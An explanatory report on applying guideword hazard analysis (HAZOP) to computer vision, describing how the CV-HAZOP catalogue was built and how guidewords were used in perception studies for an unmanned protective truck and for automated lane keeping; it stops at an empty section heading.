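# Guideword hazard analysis of computer vision and learned perception systems

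## What a guideword study is and why camera systems need one

Guideword hazard analysis is a method for working out, before an accident, how a system could go wrong. People who know the system divide it into parts, list the properties of each part, and combine every property with a set of short prompts, called guidewords, such as "no", "more" or "other than". Each combination is a question for the group to answer. The best-known form is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which chemical engineers developed for process plants and others have since applied to drilling rigs, software and robots. In the 2010s researchers applied it to computer vision, which extracts information from images, and published CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of more than 900 entries.

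### Origin and procedure

HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), a team of three met three days a week for four months in the early 1960s to study the design of a new phenol plant, looking for possible deviations and their consequences. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, puts the start in 1964 and traces the idea to method study, an older technique for questioning each step of a job. ICI staff first tried the full procedure on a boiler plant in 1968. Courses for outsiders followed in 1974, shortly after an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England killed 28 people. The accident drew interest to the method, and the first course filled up. According to Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, the plant had installed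 a bypass pipe around a cracked vessel without fully assessing the possible effects of the change.

A study starts from a model of the system. For a chemical plant this is usually the piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing that shows the pipes, vessels, valves and instruments. The team divides the drawing into sections small enough that a designer can explain what each one is for, say, carrying solvent from a store to a tank at a given rate. That explanation is the design intent. The team then names the section's parameters, the properties that describe how it operates: flow, pressure, temperature, level, composition. Finally it applies the guidewords. Seven of them turn up in nearly every HAZOP, here with plant examples along the lines that Mocellin and colleagues give:

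| Guideword | Deviation from the intent | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| No | No part of the intent happens | No flow |
| More | Quantitative increase | Higher flow rate |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Lower temperature |
| As well as | The intent happens, with something added | Impurities in the product |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | Incomplete transfer of a fluid |
| Reverse | The logical opposite happens | Backward flow in a pipe |
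| Other than | Something else happens instead | Transfer of the wrong material |

Many studies add words for time and order, such as "early", "late", "before" and "after".

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) contain a flow chart that applies the guideword "more" to "flow". The team first asks whether more flow is possible in the pipe. Mocellin and colleagues list extra pumping capacity, higher pressure on the suction side of the pump, a denser fluid and a control fault as typical causes. If one of these is credible, the team asks whether the extra flow would be hazardous or keep the plant from running efficiently. If the pipe fills a solvent tank, for example, more flow could overfill it and cause a spill. The team then asks whether the operator would know and, if not, specifies a means of detection, such as a level alarm. Next, it looks for a change in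 the plant or the working method that would prevent the deviation, make it less likely or protect against its consequences. It judges whether the change is worth the cost and names a person to carry it out before moving to the next deviation. A secretary records each deviation in a worksheet row, with columns for causes, consequences, safeguards and actions.

The team normally has five to eight members, including the designers and the people who will run the plant. Its chairperson knows HAZOP and is independent of the operator. The team uses the meeting to find problems, and the guidelines advise leaving difficult solutions for later. Some pairs of guideword and parameter are meaningless, such as "reverse temperature", and a sensible team skips them, although Crawley recalls a period when teams applied every guideword to every parameter.

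A guideword study relies on judgment, so two competent teams can produce different worksheets for the same plant. Mocellin and colleagues warn that the formal structure can give practitioners a false sense of having covered everything. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, points out that no systematic procedure exists for adapting the guidewords to a new field, so the quality of the adaptation depends on the expertise of whoever makes it.

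### From scene to output

Information flows through a camera system much as fluid flows through pipes. Light from a source such as the sun or a headlamp travels through the air, which may hold fog or rain, and bounces off objects, sometimes several times, before part of it reaches the lens. The lens focuses the light on a sensor, whose electronics turn it into a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. An algorithm uses these numbers to compute a statement about the scene, for example that a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead. In a vehicle, other software uses that statement to steer or brake. Information can be lost at any point. Fog can scatter the light, a dirty lens can blur it, the sensor can saturate in direct sun, and the algorithm can round its numbers or pick the wrong interpretation.

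Three vision tasks recur in the studies of this subject. The first, stereo vision, estimates distance from two cameras mounted side by side. A near object appears at clearly different horizontal positions in the two images, a far object at almost the same position. If *d* is this shift in pixels (the disparity), *f* the focal length of the cameras in pixels and *B* the distance between them, the distance to the object is

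*Z* = *f* × *B* / *d*.

With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a disparity of 35 pixels means a distance of 10 metres, and a disparity of 7 pixels means 50 metres. Underestimating the disparity by one pixel changes the 10 metres to 10.3, but the 50 metres to 58.3. The distance estimate depends on finding the same physical point in both images. This can fail on a blank wall, which has no distinctive points, or on a row of railings, where many points look alike.

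Object detection finds certain kinds of objects, such as cars or people, and usually reports each as a labelled rectangle in the image. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel a class, such as road, sky, vegetation or vehicle. Current systems for both tasks rely mostly on machine learning, in which a program learns from large numbers of example images instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

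A tester needs ground truth, the reference answer for a test image, to score any of these outputs. For stereo vision this may be a distance map from a laser scanner; for segmentation it is often an image in which people have marked the class of every region. Ground truth is expensive to make and contains errors. Fog, glass and mirrors, for example, can cause errors in the laser scanner as well as in the camera being tested.

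### Why testing cannot cover everything

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a program meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it can do its real task, including under difficult conditions. Validating a vision algorithm mostly means running it on a collection of test images and comparing its output with the ground truth. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, three of the researchers behind CV-HAZOP, write that algorithms with high scores on public benchmarks often do rather poorly in the real world. They attribute this to the limits of the benchmarks, because people test each new algorithm on the benchmark data but rarely test the data itself.

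Collecting more images does not by itself solve the problem. Take a small monochrome picture of 640 by 480 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel. Each of its 307,200 pixels can have any of 256 brightness values, so the number of different pictures is

256^307,200 ≈ 10^739,811.

A computer that examined a billion pictures a second for the age of the universe would get through fewer than 10^27. Nearly all possible pictures are meaningless noise that no camera will ever record, but even if only one in 10^700,000 were realistic, 10^39,811 realistic pictures would remain.

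The usual remedy in software testing is to form equivalence classes, groups of inputs that a program should treat alike, and to try one or a few members of each. For a program that checks whether a customer is an adult, the classes are easy to write down: ages below 18, ages of 18 and over, and invalid entries such as negative numbers. Nobody knows how to do the same for pictures. There is no formula that picks out, from all possible grids of numbers, exactly those that show a tree, let alone those that show anything except a car. Even in words the boundaries are hard to draw. (Does a picture of a bare trunk behind a fence belong to the trees?)

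Zendel and colleagues propose grouping test images into classes by known difficulty. All images with glare form one class, for example, and a tester picks one of them to represent it. They argue that a good list of such difficulties would let testers choose the right 100 kilometres of driving instead of driving a million. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and how well one image can represent its class is an open question. Low sun on wet asphalt and the headlamps of an oncoming car both produce glare, yet they may upset an algorithm in different ways. Still, a tester can use the list to see which difficulties are missing from a dataset, which a large collection of images alone would not reveal. Robot engineers have a similar problem. Guiochet considers testing insufficient for robots that move through unstructured surroundings, because nobody can guarantee that the tests include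 all the main scenarios.

### Hazards, visual hazards and triggering conditions

The word "hazard" has a narrower meaning in safety engineering than in the CV-HAZOP catalogue. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) defines a hazard for road vehicles as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, such as braking hard on a motorway for no reason. The CV-HAZOP catalogue lists visual hazards, which are situations or relations in the scene, camera or algorithm that can degrade a vision system's output, such as a reflection in a shop window, low contrast between a grey coat and a grey wall, or sensor noise. A visual hazard need not cause harm by itself. Glare that blinds a parked car's camera only spoils an image, but the same glare may lead to a collision if the car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour behind a slowing lorry.

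ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. The insufficiency may be in the specification, as when the developers never considered an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short. An older family of standards, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electrical and electronic systems, such as a random hardware failure, whereas SOTIF concerns vehicles that behave dangerously without such faults. ISO lists an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the possible causes, and it considers these factors particularly relevant to machine learning.

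A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake. The insufficiency is the limited accuracy of the perception, which was already present but caused no hazardous behaviour until that circumstance arose. Someone is harmed only if more goes wrong, for instance if another car is following closely and its driver fails to react in time.

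Many visual hazards could be triggering conditions. ISO calls something a "potential triggering condition" until someone has established that it can set off the reaction in question, and most entries in a general catalogue have that status for any given vehicle. Some triggering conditions are not visual, such as a driver switching on a motorway function in a city. The vocabulary is also newer than the catalogue, which its creators first presented in 2015, four years before ISO issued the forerunner of its SOTIF standard.

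### Other methods, and the choice of HAZOP

HAZOP is one of several methods of searching for hazards, which differ mainly in where the analyst begins. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes one component at a time, assumes that it fails, and traces the effects. According to the New South Wales Department of Planning, FMEA identifies important single failures, but it is poor at finding combinations of failures and does not cover why a component failed. For a camera, it works well on a broken cable or a dead sensor, but much less well on a working camera that faces a white lorry against a bright sky.

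Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. The analyst picks one undesired event, such as "own car hits the car in front", and traces it back through "and" and "or" branches to the combinations of causes that could produce it, such as excessive speed *and* insufficient braking. The result can be very detailed, but somebody must already know which event to put at the top.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the American engineer Nancy Leveson, starts with a system's control loops. The analyst draws the commands and feedback in each loop, then asks what would happen if the controller failed to give a command, gave it wrongly, gave it too early or too late, or ended it at the wrong moment. In a car, the command might be "brake". The analyst considers a degraded image only later, as one reason the controller might have acted on wrong data.

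Zendel and colleagues give two reasons for choosing HAZOP over failure mode analysis and fault trees. The first is that HAZOP is feasible when little is known about the system at the start. Similarly, Guiochet chose it for robots partly because analysts can apply it at the beginning of development, whereas fault trees and failure mode analysis suit more advanced stages. The second reason is that the guidewords give analysts a source of inspiration that the other two methods lack. This would be a weaker reason to prefer HAZOP to STPA, which Zendel and colleagues do not discuss, because STPA's standard questions about each command also serve as prompts.

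The plant engineers' advice somewhat conflicts with that first reason. According to the New South Wales guidelines, a study's success depends on complete and up-to-date drawings, and a street has no drawings. It has no design intent either, so "more" and "less" must refer to what a vision system's developers expect of a scene rather than what an engineer specified. A HAZOP on computer vision in general, with no particular camera or vehicle in mind, therefore needs a substitute for the plant diagram before anyone can apply the guidewords.

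## Building the catalogue: how CV-HAZOP was made

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues replaced the plant diagram with a model of how information travels from a scene, through a camera, to a program's output. They divided this route into seven parts, described the parts with 52 parameters, and applied 17 guidewords to each parameter. The work took a year and produced 947 entries.

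### Origins in the VITRO project

The four authors, Oliver Zendel, Markus Murschitz, Martin Humenberger and Wolfgang Herzner, worked at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna. R3-COP, a project in the European research programme ARTEMIS, funded the study. The hazard list was part of a larger toolset, VITRO ("Model Based Vision Testing for Robustness"). In a poster about VITRO, AIT (2014) described software that builds 3D scenes from a domain description, renders test images with their ground truth, and groups similar images so that a tester can pick a few from each group. Such software needs a list of difficult situations to build. AIT reasoned that flaws and hazards that affected earlier systems would probably challenge new ones under similar conditions, and it chose HAZOP to collect that experience systematically.

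According to Zendel's doctoral dissertation, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), a first sketch of the approach appeared in 2013. The full method followed in the 2015 conference paper. A 2017 journal version, reprinted in the dissertation, describes the procedure more fully and adds to the experiments.

### Light first, then data

Zendel and colleagues built their own model of vision around information, which they define as data that somebody has given a meaning. For example, a grid of brightness values becomes information when it is interpreted as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". In this model a hazard is any circumstance that causes a loss of information. They could instead have started from an existing theory of vision, such as the one the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 from the standpoint of human perception, which Aloimonos and Shulman later extended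 with the concepts of stability and robustness.

In the model, information travels as light outside the camera and as digital data inside the system. At the start, the scene contains all the information needed to solve the task, but only light can bring it to the camera. From there on, every step can remove or distort some of it.

Several older theories went into this picture. Communication theory supplied the general scheme of a transmitter, a receiver and noise in between. The sampling theorem states how densely one must sample a signal to reproduce it, and so explains why cameras sometimes record patterns that do not exist. If a lamp flickers 50 times a second and a camera with a short exposure films it at 30 frames a second, the lamp seems to pulse only 10 times a second. The third ingredient was the rendering equation from computer graphics, which gives the light that leaves a point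 on a surface in the direction of the camera. In simplified form:

light leaving the point = light emitted there + the sum, over all incoming directions, of (incoming light × share reflected towards the camera × cosine of the angle of incidence)

The incoming light may have left another surface, so the equation is recursive. Zendel and colleagues write that the terms correspond to the various influences on an image, but they do not match each term to a part of their model. A fairly easy match is to assign emitted light to the light sources, reflected light to a single object, and light arriving from other surfaces to the relations between objects. The journal version adds a fourth ingredient, control theory, which describes how a system acquires information from its environment, processes it and reacts.

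Zendel and colleagues assign each hazard to the place where it first occurs, so fog that makes a stereo algorithm fail is listed under the medium. Arranging the list by symptoms would put almost everything under "algorithm", because every hazard eventually appears as a wrong output.

This rule makes it harder to start from a bad picture and find the matching entry. The journal version gives eight identifiers for hazards that caused overexposure in three stereo datasets (26, 125, 479, 482, 655, 707, 1043 and 1120), and they are spread over the light sources, single objects, groups of objects and the camera. A tester who sees a washed-out patch has to look in all these places, because the cause may be a strong lamp, a shiny surface, a lack of shadow or something else.

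Some systems deliberately interfere with the light by projecting a known pattern onto objects to measure their shape. The catalogue has no entry for the pattern itself, because it helps the algorithm. A failure of the pattern is a hazard, however, for example when two projectors disturb each other.

### Seven locations

Zendel and colleagues draw the model as five boxes: light sources, medium, object, observer and algorithm. Their shorter article on the method counts these as five locations, but the full analysis has seven. One addition is "objects", a location separate from the singular "object", which covers the interactions that arise because light can pass from object to object in a loop. The other comes from dividing the observer, meaning the camera, into optomechanics and electronics to simplify the analysis.

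| Location | What it covers | Examples of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Light sources | The sun, lamps, headlamps, projectors | Number, position, intensity |
| Medium | Whatever the light passes through, such as air or water | Transparency, particles |
| Object | One thing in the scene | Size, texture, reflectance |
| Objects | Relations between several things | Relative positions, occlusion, shadowing |
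| Observer: optomechanics | The lens system and its mechanical parts | Aperture, transmittance of the optics |
| Observer: electronics | The sensor and the first processing of its data | Exposure, resolution |
| Algorithm | The program that interprets the image | Models |

A later user of the list put an annotated copy online as *CV-HAZOP Checklist*. It lists eight parameters for the light sources, five for the medium and ten for the single object. If the copy follows the published analysis, the other four locations share the remaining 29 of the 52 parameters.

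The five parameters of the medium are:

- *transparency*: how strongly the medium dims light of each wavelength over a given distance;
- *spectrum*: its colour, that is, which wavelengths it absorbs;
- *texture*: patterns that come from variations in density or from surfaces, such as waves on water;
- *wave properties*: its effect on polarisation (the direction in which light waves vibrate) and coherence (whether they stay in step);
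- *particles*: the effects of the particles that make up the medium.

### Seventeen guidewords

Zendel and colleagues kept the seven basic guidewords and added ten for space and time, adapting some from earlier HAZOP practice. A pair of opposites, such as "close / remote", counts as one guideword.

| Group | Guideword | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | A surface reflects no light at all |
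| Basic | More | The light contains higher frequencies than expected |
| Basic | Less | The medium is thinner than expected |
| Basic | As well as | Two lights shine on the same object |
| Basic | Part of | Another object hides part of an object |
| Basic | Reverse | A light source casts a shadow instead of giving light |
| Basic | Other than | A light source emits a different pattern of light |
| Spatial | Where else | Light reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction |
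| Spatial | Spatial periodic | A light source projects a repeating pattern |
| Spatial | Spatial aperiodic | The texture on an object is random |
| Spatial | Close / remote | Objects far away appear too small |
| Spatial | In front of / behind | One object completely hides another |
| Temporal | Early / late | The camera's iris opens too early |
| Temporal | Before / after | The flash fires after the exposure has ended |
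| Temporal | Faster / slower | An object moves faster than expected |
| Temporal | Temporal periodic | A light flickers at 50 hertz |
| Temporal | Temporal aperiodic | A light source cuts out at random |

The basic guidewords have slightly different meanings in CV-HAZOP than in chemical plant analysis. "More" and "less" mean more or less than expected, but the catalogue doesn't specify whose expectation applies until a tester names a task. "No" means that no information can be derived. A lamp always has a position, so "no" became "position not known" for that parameter. The hazard listed there is that an algorithm cannot connect a shadow with the lamp that casts it and may mistake the shadow for an object.

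The size of the study follows directly from the two lists:

52 parameters × 17 guidewords = 884 combinations.

Splitting every pair of opposites would give 22 guidewords and 1,144 combinations. The public checklist does separate "close" from "remote" and "faster" from "slower", so counting its guidewords will not give 17.

Zendel and colleagues warn that too few parameters leave a location insufficiently modelled, so the analysis will probably have gaps, while too many take more effort and produce redundant entries. The time for a HAZOP also grows in proportion to the number of guidewords. If three people each spend ten minutes on every combination, the 884 combinations take 442 hours of work before the first meeting. One more parameter adds 8.5 hours, and one more guideword adds 26.

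A single extra parameter can help analysts find hazards they might otherwise miss. If transparency had been the medium's only parameter, they would still have found fog as a uniform dimming of the view. They would have been less likely to find entry 266, in which a particle very close to the camera, such as a snowflake, covers a large part of the scene and the program confuses it with a real object. That entry comes from combining the parameter "particles" with the guideword "close". The extra parameter also causes some duplication, because more particles usually mean less transparency, and one checklist row under "particles" only refers the reader to "transparency".

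### A year of interpretation

Each contributor went through combinations, tried to give each one a meaning, and worked out the consequences for the system. Contributors worked in parallel, and each location was covered by at least three of the four authors. The group then compared and discussed the results, merged them and removed duplicates. In a plant study, the team usually meets from the start. Working in parallel prevents one person's first idea from steering everyone else, but contributors can't build on each other's suggestions as they arise.

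The contributors had experience in testing, safety analysis and computer vision. In the conference paper, Zendel and three co-authors thank six other people for extensive contributions: Lawitzky, Wichert and Feiten of Siemens in Munich, Köthe of the HCI in Heidelberg, Fischer of Fraunhofer IPA, and Zinner of AIT. That makes ten contributors, but Zendel and colleagues mention nine experts in their shorter article. None of the listed affiliations is a car maker, although most later uses of the catalogue concern road scenes.

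A combination counted as meaningful if at least one contributor found an interpretation for it. This rule kept unusual ideas that only one person had, along with far-fetched ones. A combination could have several meanings, and each meaning could have several consequences, so 884 combinations could yield 947 entries even though many yielded none.

Zendel and colleagues summarised the outcome in a matrix with one row per location and one column per guideword. Each cell gives the share of the location's parameters for which the guideword had a meaning. Most of the basic guidewords score reasonably high, but some of the added ones leave cells nearly empty. They explain that spatial guidewords do not apply to a number of parameters at various locations. "Close" and "remote", for example, do not apply to the camera's electronics, where a parameter such as exposure time has no position. Temporal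 guidewords fit poorly with the medium and the optomechanics, since a component such as a lens normally has no schedule and so cannot be late.

Even in these sparse parts of the matrix, the authors say, the combinations led them to interpretations they would hardly have found otherwise. They also aim for as many meaningful entries as possible, which encourages contributors to include somewhat far-fetched ones. In entry 98, a light source moves towards or away from the observer, and the Doppler effect shifts its colour, which confuses the algorithm. But a car approaching at 100 kilometres an hour shifts the wavelength of its headlamps by less than one part in ten million, which no ordinary camera would register. Since the catalogue covers vision in general, anyone using it for a particular task has to remove such entries first.

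### One parameter, guideword by guideword

Nineteen rows of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, numbered 178 to 196, cover the transparency of the medium. The table shows a selection of them. The situations in the last column are illustrations and do not come from the catalogue.

| Guideword | Meaning in the catalogue | Hazard in the catalogue | Possible situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The medium lets no light through | The camera detects nothing inside it | Thick smoke in a tunnel |
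| More | The medium is clearer than expected | Overexposure; mismatches from unusually high contrast | Mountain air, for a program tuned in a hazy city |
| Less | The medium is denser than expected | Underexposure; mismatches from low contrast | Drizzle at dusk |
| As well as | Two media differ in optical thickness, and light bends between them | The object appears displaced | A kerb under a deep puddle |
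| Remote | Transparency falls with distance | Distant objects are too faint to detect | Light fog on a long straight road |
| Faster | The medium moves very fast and its structure smears | The program cannot tell it from a solid object | Spray behind a lorry |
| Temporal periodic | Transparency changes in a regular rhythm | The quality of the output rises and falls with it | Steam from a vent that opens every few seconds |

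A program that has only worked in haze may depend on it, for instance to tell near objects from far ones. Clear air can then be a hazard, which few people would think of without the guideword "more".

"Remote" describes a relation that one can calculate. If 99 per cent of the light passes through each metre of a thin fog, the share that remains after *d* metres is 0.99^*d*. This is 90 per cent at 10 metres, 61 per cent at 50 metres and 13 per cent at 200 metres. The same fog is therefore harmless for a parking camera but serious for one monitoring a motorway.

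The entries for "As well as" show how much freedom the analysts had in interpreting a guideword. Besides the entry in the table, the checklist has one in which two media have the *same* optical thickness, so an algorithm can hardly find the border between them. Both entries are sensible, but no one would have predicted the pair from the guideword alone.

Nine of the 17 guidewords have at least one row for transparency in the checklist. The other eight are "part of", "reverse", "where else", "spatial periodic", "spatial aperiodic", "in front of / behind", "early / late" and "before / after". Some of these could easily be applied to transparency, though the checklist does not include the following readings there. "Reverse" could mean a medium that sends out light instead of letting it through, such as fog that glows in a car's own headlamps. "Spatial aperiodic" could mean drifting patches of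 fog, and "in front of" a fog bank between the camera and the car ahead.

An empty cell is not necessarily a gap, though, because the parameters overlap, and analysts who missed a hazard in one cell could still record it in another. Irregular patches of fog have an entry under the medium's *texture*, where the hazard is that a program mistakes opaque zones for solid objects. The glowing fog has a similar entry among the light sources, a "shining medium" that lights the scene from all sides and leaves no shadows. The overlap also makes it hard to tell from the matrix alone which hazards the list lacks.

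### Eight entries

Each entry lists a meaning, its consequence for the scene or image, and the resulting hazard for the task. The eight entries below cover all seven locations. Their numbers are the hazard identifiers (HIDs), which let researchers refer to the same entry in different studies.

| HID | Location and parameter | Guideword | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | Light sources, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Too much light in the scene | Overexposure of lit objects |
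| 254 | Medium, particles | As well as | Particles are as large as the light's wavelength | Scattering of the kind seen in fog | Impaired vision |
| 481 | Object, reflectance | As well as | The surface is partly shiny and partly dull | Diffuse reflection with a glaring highlight | Glare disturbs object recognition |
| 617 | Objects, occlusion | Part of | Something hides part of the object | The visible rest looks different from the whole | The program takes it for another object |
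| 706 | Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is closer than expected | Larger reflections | The program takes the mirrored scene for real |
| 1059 | Optomechanics, aperture | Where else | Reflections between the lenses project the outline of the aperture | Ghosting in the image | The program takes the ghost for an object |
| 1123 | Electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | The sensor captures less light | Dark details that the program cannot match |
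| 1350 | Algorithm, models | Part of | Models are incomplete | The system works with incomplete model data | Missed or false detections |

Some of these entries nearly specify a test image. To test entry 1059, a tester needs a bright light near the edge of the view and a lens that produces ghosts. Testing entry 706 needs only a large shop window close to the camera. Entry 1350 is much less specific. It names no model and does not say what is missing, so it covers everything from an omitted camera distortion to a kind of vehicle absent from the training images. The entry is correct, but someone would have to break it into many specific ones before building a test from it.

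Meanings and consequences are not harmful in themselves. Entry 248, for example, reads "less particles", with the consequence that one can see farther, and its hazard column is blank. The last column is called "Hazards" in the conference paper, "Example" in the journal version and "Risk" in the public checklist, but its text is mostly the same or very similar. In the journal version, each row represents one hazard, and the last column describes how it might appear in an application.

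### 947, 1,470 or about 1,500

Published figures for the catalogue's size differ. The conference paper and the journal version both give 947 unique and meaningful entries. In *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems*, a talk at AIT, Murschitz (2018) spoke of about 1,500 potential weaknesses. Zendel's dissertation gives "over 1000" entries in the abstract and 1,470 in the summary of the journal paper.

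The 2017 journal version already contains entry 1350 but gives the total as 947, so later growth of the catalogue does not explain the high identifiers. Entries that appear in both the annotated checklist and the journal version have the same numbers, which suggests that nobody has since inserted rows between the old ones.

More probably, the higher figures count all rows and the lower one counts only rows with content of their own. Many rows in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* have none. Rows 34 to 36 contain the word "MISSING" where the meaning should be, and rows 296 and 297 repeat the meaning of the row above and are otherwise blank. Eleven of the 13 rows on the wave properties of the medium refer to another row for the hazard. Confirming this inference would require a count of all the rows with independent content. The difference affects percentages calculated from the list, since 100 hazards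 are 11 per cent of 947 entries but 7 per cent of 1,470.

The creators put the list on the VITRO website for anyone to use, invited others to extend it, and promised to maintain it and moderate changes. In April 2023 Zendel still described the full list as freely available online. It is unconfirmed whether the website still carries the list in late 2026 or whether anyone maintains it, so a project that relies on the identifiers would be safer keeping its own copy.

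After the original list, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues published *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023), a HAZOP of cameras together with LiDAR, the laser scanners that many automated vehicles carry. They released its results publicly as well.

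## Guideword studies of perception in particular vehicles and robots

CV-HAZOP follows light from a scene to an algorithm without specifying the algorithm's purpose. A team building a particular vehicle knows what the perception system has to report, such as the position of the lane or the distance to the car ahead, and can apply the guidewords directly to those reports. For example, "No" applied to "pedestrian" means that the software fails to report a pedestrian, for whatever reason. The analysts then work backwards to the causes and forwards to what the vehicle will do.

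### A driverless truck on the hard shoulder

On German motorways, a protective truck follows maintenance vehicles along the hard shoulder to shield the workers from traffic. The aFAS project aimed to run such a truck at about 10 kilometres an hour without a driver or supervisor. Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues looked for hazards before anyone had designed the system in detail (*Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, 2018, first presented in 2016). They judged HAZOP unsuitable without modification because the standard has no guidewords for an automated vehicle's tasks.

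In place of a plant diagram they drew a skill graph, which shows the abilities the truck needs and how each depends on others. Selecting the relevant object, for example, depends on perceiving objects and on perceiving the edges of the hard shoulder. Each skill has parameters. For "perceive objects" these include relative position, extent and speed. Bagschik and colleagues then wrote separate keywords for three kinds of skill:

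| Kind of skill | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Perception | No, nonexistent, erroneous, too large, too small |
| Planning | Not relevant, relevant object not considered, conflicting, physically not possible |
| Action | Absent, wrong, unattended, too large, too small |

Many readers will know these words from *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Hawkins's practical guidance for the car industry from the University of York, which credits the German paper. The words come from a study of one slow truck with a very narrow task. Hawkins advises analysts to add or replace keywords where necessary, and Bagschik and colleagues expected vehicles with a wider range of functions to need more detailed categories.

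The keywords produced 37 malfunctions across 16 functions. Whether a malfunction is hazardous depends on the situation, so the researchers combined each one with simplified scenes that specified the road markings, the traffic, the truck's speed and a few other properties, mostly with two or three values each. For example, the weather was either "valid" or "invalid", and the hard shoulder held nothing, a solid object or a vulnerable one. A database generated 5,328 combinations for each of the truck's four operating modes, 21,312 in all. It then discarded those in which the mode did not use the function, more than one thing went wrong at once, or the malfunction made no sense in the scene (a truck cannot overlook an object on an empty hard shoulder). That left 1,462 events, of which a team of experts judged 750 hazardous. In one hazardous event, the truck drives at 10 kilometres an hour and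 its software ignores a person or animal ahead.

Bagschik and colleagues found that several events led to the same hazard, so the experts repeatedly assessed much the same thing. The researchers could not prove that the list was complete and knew of no measure of completeness.

In this study, "hazardous" was a yes-or-no judgment. In *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) rated the risks of the same truck in group meetings with experts from the project's industrial partners. The contributors had between one and more than ten years of experience. The ratings followed the ISO 26262 scale, which runs from QM (ordinary quality management suffices) through automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, with D the strictest. A rating depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and how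 well the people involved can avert the harm.

Detecting people and other obstacles received only QM, because the people in these scenarios can generally control the situation at such a low speed. Keeping within the lines of the hard shoulder received ASIL B, because a truck that drifts over them enters the motorway's right lane. The experts originally rated this requirement ASIL D, but later added a separate limit on the steering angle, which took over the D rating. With that limit, the truck would drift more slowly and other drivers would have more time to react, so the requirement on perception dropped to B.

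### A camera that keeps its lane

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, apply guidewords at the point where the perception system passes its representation of the surroundings to the decision-making software. That software has no other source to check the representation against, so it can follow its rules correctly and still drive into someone. Some error is normal, because every sensor has limited resolution and every computation takes time, but Molloy and McDermid call a seriously wrong representation a "hazardous internal system state".

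They went through eleven classical guidewords, dropped "before" and "after", and added "intermittent". The examples below are theirs, except those for "less", "reverse" and "early", which are this report's own illustrations.

| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | Misses a relevant element | Trees partly hide pedestrians at a crossing |
| More | Reports several elements too many | Joints in concrete pass for taxiway lines |
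| Less | Misses several elements | Only one of three lane lines appears |
| As well as | Reports something that is not there | A cloud formation appears as a crossing truck |
| Part of | Misses an element that is there | One pedestrian partly hides another |
| Other than | Assigns the wrong class | The moon becomes an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | Gets a sign wrong | An approaching pedestrian seems to walk away |
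| Early | Reports sooner than safety requires | The car brakes for someone far away |
| Late | Reports later than safety requires | Recognition of a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Intermittent | Reports an element in some images only | A detection flickers, or its class keeps changing |

The guidewords "no" and "part of" have nearly the same definition here. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge the overlap and suggest that experience might reduce several of the guidewords to false positives and false negatives, but "more" and "less" would remain useful for counting errors. Many deviations are harmless. The truck detected in the clouds will probably vanish as the car drives on, but braking for the moon could cause a rear-end collision.

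To demonstrate the method, they analysed automated lane keeping as a set of scenarios, each specifying a road type, a goal, preconditions and correct behaviour. The worksheet has columns for the function, parameter, guideword, deviation, hazard, situation, consequences, causes and resulting safety requirements. For lane centring by camera, the parameters are the drivable area, the lane markings, the car's position in the lane, its orientation, and the current and predicted curvature of the lane. The first five parameters have 21 deviations, out of 50 possible pairs of parameter and guideword, and most of the 21 have separate rows for motorways, A roads and towns. For example, if the camera mistakes another line for a lane marking, the car may end up on the hard shoulder of a motorway or on the pavement in a town.

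"Less" applied to the predicted curvature shows how a measurement error becomes a vehicle hazard. A car in a bend of radius *r* at speed *v* has a sideways acceleration of

*a* = *v*² / *r*,

which a United Nations regulation limits to 3 metres per second squared in normal operation. In a bend with a radius of 300 metres the car may therefore drive at up to 108 kilometres an hour. If the camera estimates the radius at 400 metres, the software will consider 125 kilometres an hour acceptable, and the real acceleration will be 4. The car may then cross into the next lane.

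The tables give much less detail about causes. They repeat the same few phrases from row to row, such as "incorrect interpretation of camera data" and "environmental factors obscure markings". The second phrase could refer to snow, glare, worn paint or a wet road at night. A tester would need different images for each, and CV-HAZOP supplies that detail.

A lane-centring study by Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined components in more detail. Hawkins reports that they applied seven guidewords to each of 24 functions: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked function. The 168 combinations yielded 113 hazardous malfunctions. An STPA of the same system yielded more than 1,000 causal factors, but the two totals count different things, so they do not show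 which method found more. Hawkins considers the guideword analysis very detailed but less concerned with how the whole vehicle behaves.

### An underwater robot and its neural network

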